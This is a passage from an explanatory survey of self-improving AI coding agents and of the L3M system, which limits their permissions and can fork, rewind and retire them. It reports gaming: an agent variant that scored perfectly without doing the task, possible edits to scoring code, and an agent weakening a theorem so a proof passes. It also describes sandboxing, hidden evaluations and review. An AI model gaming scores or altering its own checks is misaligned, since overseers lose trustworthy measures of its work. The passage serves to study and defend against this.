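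*SwarmResearch* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches in a single run. Its agents improve a program rather than their own code. An orchestrator gives each agent a separate copy of an earlier version of the program. "Explorers" begin with a fresh context, while "optimizers" start with a copy of the conversation of the agent that wrote that version. Optimizers can read what that agent tried and why those attempts failed, which helps with small refinements. But a long history of small refinements makes an agent less likely to try something completely different, so explorers don't receive it.

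Like DGM, SwarmResearch keeps promising versions that aren't yet the best. It beat an evolution-based system on 13 of 15 open-ended problems and another multi-agent system on 10, but each system ran only once per problem.

Agents can also change their own code in the middle of a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a software issue. The agent therefore first tests a changed tool on the task itself, where a fault can spoil work in progress.

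### Choosing parents by their descendants

DGM's successors are mostly designed to get more information from each test. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, or HGM (2025), evaluates possible parents by their own test results and those of all their descendants. For each one, it counts the successes, s, and failures, f, in these combined results and draws a random number from a distribution with mean (1 + s) / (2 + s + f). The agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent.

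Suppose agent P solves 6 of 10 tasks, and its descendants solve 4 of 20. Agent Q solves 4 of 10, and its descendants solve 13 of 20. The mean for P is 11/32, or 0.34, and the mean for Q is 18/32, or 0.56. HGM will usually select Q, although P itself scored higher.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept this method but gave the editing agent more evidence. The system, MGM, can compare one agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. In the second case, the failing agent reads the other's log and adapts a useful behavior to its own code. This isn't a merge, because no code passes directly between the agents and both remain in the archive.

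| Test | Starting agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60-task subset | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60-task subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after evolving on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after evolving on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

Both systems used the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and the same number of tests. MGM led by three tasks on SWE-bench Verified, which could easily be chance. It led by about nine tasks on Polyglot, and its better results on two other benchmarks suggest that its edits were useful beyond the tasks used to develop them. MGM's agent scored 93.3% on the full Polyglot benchmark with Qwen and 96.9% with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

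Much of the progress since DGM comes from newer models. MGM's starting agent scored 68.3% before any self-modification, compared with 50.0% for DGM after 80 rounds with an older model, although the two scores come from different numbers of tasks.

Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, tested the final agents on tasks not used to choose them. Across two models and two benchmarks, HGM's way of choosing parents gained 3.7 to 6.6 points over the starting agent, and the researchers' own method gained 4.3 to 7.8. That method uses a simple formula, fitted to 96 earlier edits, to predict from an edit's text whether it will help. Keeping the best of those 96 edits, without further search, produced between two fifths and two thirds of HGM's gain, so a developer with a limited budget has reason to try that before building a more elaborate method.

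In DGM, the agents can't change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Gödel Agent and Hyperagents remove part of this restriction because they can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

### Higher scores without better work

Selection favors any edit that raises the score, whatever the reason, and the simplest reason is luck. Suppose 40 agents would each solve 40% of tasks on average, but scores vary from test to test with a standard deviation of three points. The highest score will typically be 46% or 47%, although no agent is better than the others. Testing the leading agents again on new tasks exposes most of this false gain.

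A more serious problem is that an agent can score well without doing the task. Zhang and colleagues report that one variant earned a perfect score this way. Such a variant is especially harmful in an evolving archive, because its high score makes it a likely parent and its children inherit the fault. More rounds of testing with the same scoring method don't help, because the fault produces the high score.

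Performance on other tests is better evidence. DGM's best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. When the researchers replaced its model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the first agent with the same model. These gains reflect real improvements in how the agent works. The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, scoring only a little over one point higher than the first agent with two other models.

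Developers can also keep part of the evaluation secret. Darzi and colleagues describe AIDE², which keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. The scoring code also has to be stored where the agent can't edit it, or a change to that code could look like progress.

Zhang and colleagues ran all agents in isolated environments with time limits and limited network access. They let agents edit only their own Python code, monitored scores and code changes, and recorded which agent had produced each version. They also read logs and edits by hand. They found no harmful behavior and, in the main experiments, no sign that agents had memorized the hidden tests. But edits could enter the archive without human approval, so later agents might already have inherited a bad edit by the time a reviewer caught it. Liu and colleagues followed a similar procedure but gave agents no network access and no permission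 to change files on the host computer.

Rollback is easy under these conditions because a developer can return to any earlier agent in the archive, and the discarded agents have changed nothing outside their isolated environment. It is harder for an agent that handles real work, which has to affect the outside world.

### L3M: new abilities without new permissions

Amazon researchers released *L3M*, a system for running such agents, at the end of September 2026. It is written in Lean, a proof checker and programming language. An agent can extend itself by writing a Lean program, which becomes one of its tools the next time the agent starts. The program must declare what kinds of action it uses, such as reading files or fetching web pages. L3M does not load a program that uses an undeclared kind of action, and it offers a loaded program as a tool only if the agent's existing permissions cover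 everything the program declares.

For example, an agent that keeps searching a large project for unfinished work can write a program that reads all the files and returns a summary. This saves many model calls. The program only needs permission to read files, which the agent already has.

Each agent has a record that the system can add to but never edit. It includes the agent's instructions, messages, tool calls and results, each with a number and a time. The model doesn't read this record directly. Before each model call, the system works out from the record what the model should see. Three operations depend on it:

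- **Fork.** A new agent can start from any point in another agent's record. It receives the conversation up to that point, and its permissions are no wider than those of the source.
- **Rewind.** The system adds a note that the agent has returned to an earlier turn. It restores the files the agent has changed since, and the model no longer sees what happened after that turn. The full record remains.
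- **Retire.** The system deletes an agent's permissions and its working folder, so that nothing can run as that agent again. If the agent has children, the system retires all its descendants first, starting with the deepest. Their records remain.

Retiring the whole family matters because a child could otherwise keep working after the agent responsible for it had gone.

### What the proofs and tests establish

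Lean has checked proofs about the code that L3M actually runs, but each proof covers a particular check.

| What the designers proved | What remains open |
|---|---|
| A new child's permissions never exceed its parent's | A human can later give a descendant more |
| The system can restore a file to exactly what it contained before a recorded edit | This assumes that Git returns what it stored |
| By default, an action always goes to review if nobody can undo it and no permission limits its reach in advance | The reviewer may approve a bad action |
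| A program that an agent writes can directly name only approved operations | The designers support full protection from malicious code with arguments and tests, not a proof |

No theorem covers a whole session or shows that an agent's decisions are good. The designers warn that an agent working on L3M itself could get a proof to pass by weakening the theorem's statement. They recommend that someone other than the agent control the specification and the evaluation. They report no measured improvement from agents that modify themselves within L3M.

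They measured how much the restrictions reduce performance on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Every version used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task.

| System | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a command line, no review | 41.7% |
| L3M with only reversible or limited actions | 27.0% |
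| The same, without programs written by the agent | 24.3% |

The designers conclude that the restricted version can do about two thirds of what L3M can do with a command line. But the restricted version had just over half as many successful attempts, 18 compared with 34. Programs written by the agents added less than three points, which could be due to chance with 37 tasks.

L3M also did worse than Claude Code when both had a command line, so the restrictions aren't the only reason for the gap. The designers hadn't tuned L3M for efficiency, and they selected tasks that Claude Code could finish within about an hour. When another model reviewed every command, success rates hardly changed, but the number of model calls rose by about 85%. None of these tests measured how well forks, rewinds or retirement work.

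### Retiring an agent after its child has sent a web request

Suppose agent A at the online shop has two children, C and D. C edits the pricing code on its own Git branch. D may fetch pages only from the payment company's website. It opens a link there that contains an order number and confirms a new address for payment notices. The shop's developer then discovers that the address is wrong and retires A.

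L3M retires C and D first, then A. D can't send another request, but the first one has already reached the payment company.

| Item | After retirement | Can L3M undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions of A, C and D | Deleted | No need: the aim was to stop all three |
| C's edits to the price code | Still on C's branch | Yes, if the developer rewinds C before retiring it |
| The new address for payment notices | In force at the payment company | No |
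| The order number in the link | Known to the payment company | No |

If the developer forgets to rewind C, the old price code is still in Git, and they can leave C's branch out of the shop's main program. If C has already sent its changes to a server outside the shop, a later correction can replace them there, but other people may have copied the first version.

D's record shows which link it opened and when, so the developer knows what to ask the payment company to change. But if D's process crashes after sending a request and before recording the reply, the record shows only that the request started, not whether it succeeded.

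Rewinding D instead of retiring it could make matters worse. D's model would return to a point before the request, with no record of having opened the link, but the payment company would still have the new address. D might then open the link again. If the link triggered a payment instead of an address change, this could charge a customer twice. Ke's "rollback without amnesia" would avoid this, but in L3M the developer would have to tell D about the earlier request.

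By default, L3M wouldn't have sent D's request to review, because the developer had already approved the payment company's website. The developer could have chosen the stricter setting that reviews every action, or withheld web access from D until someone had checked the address.
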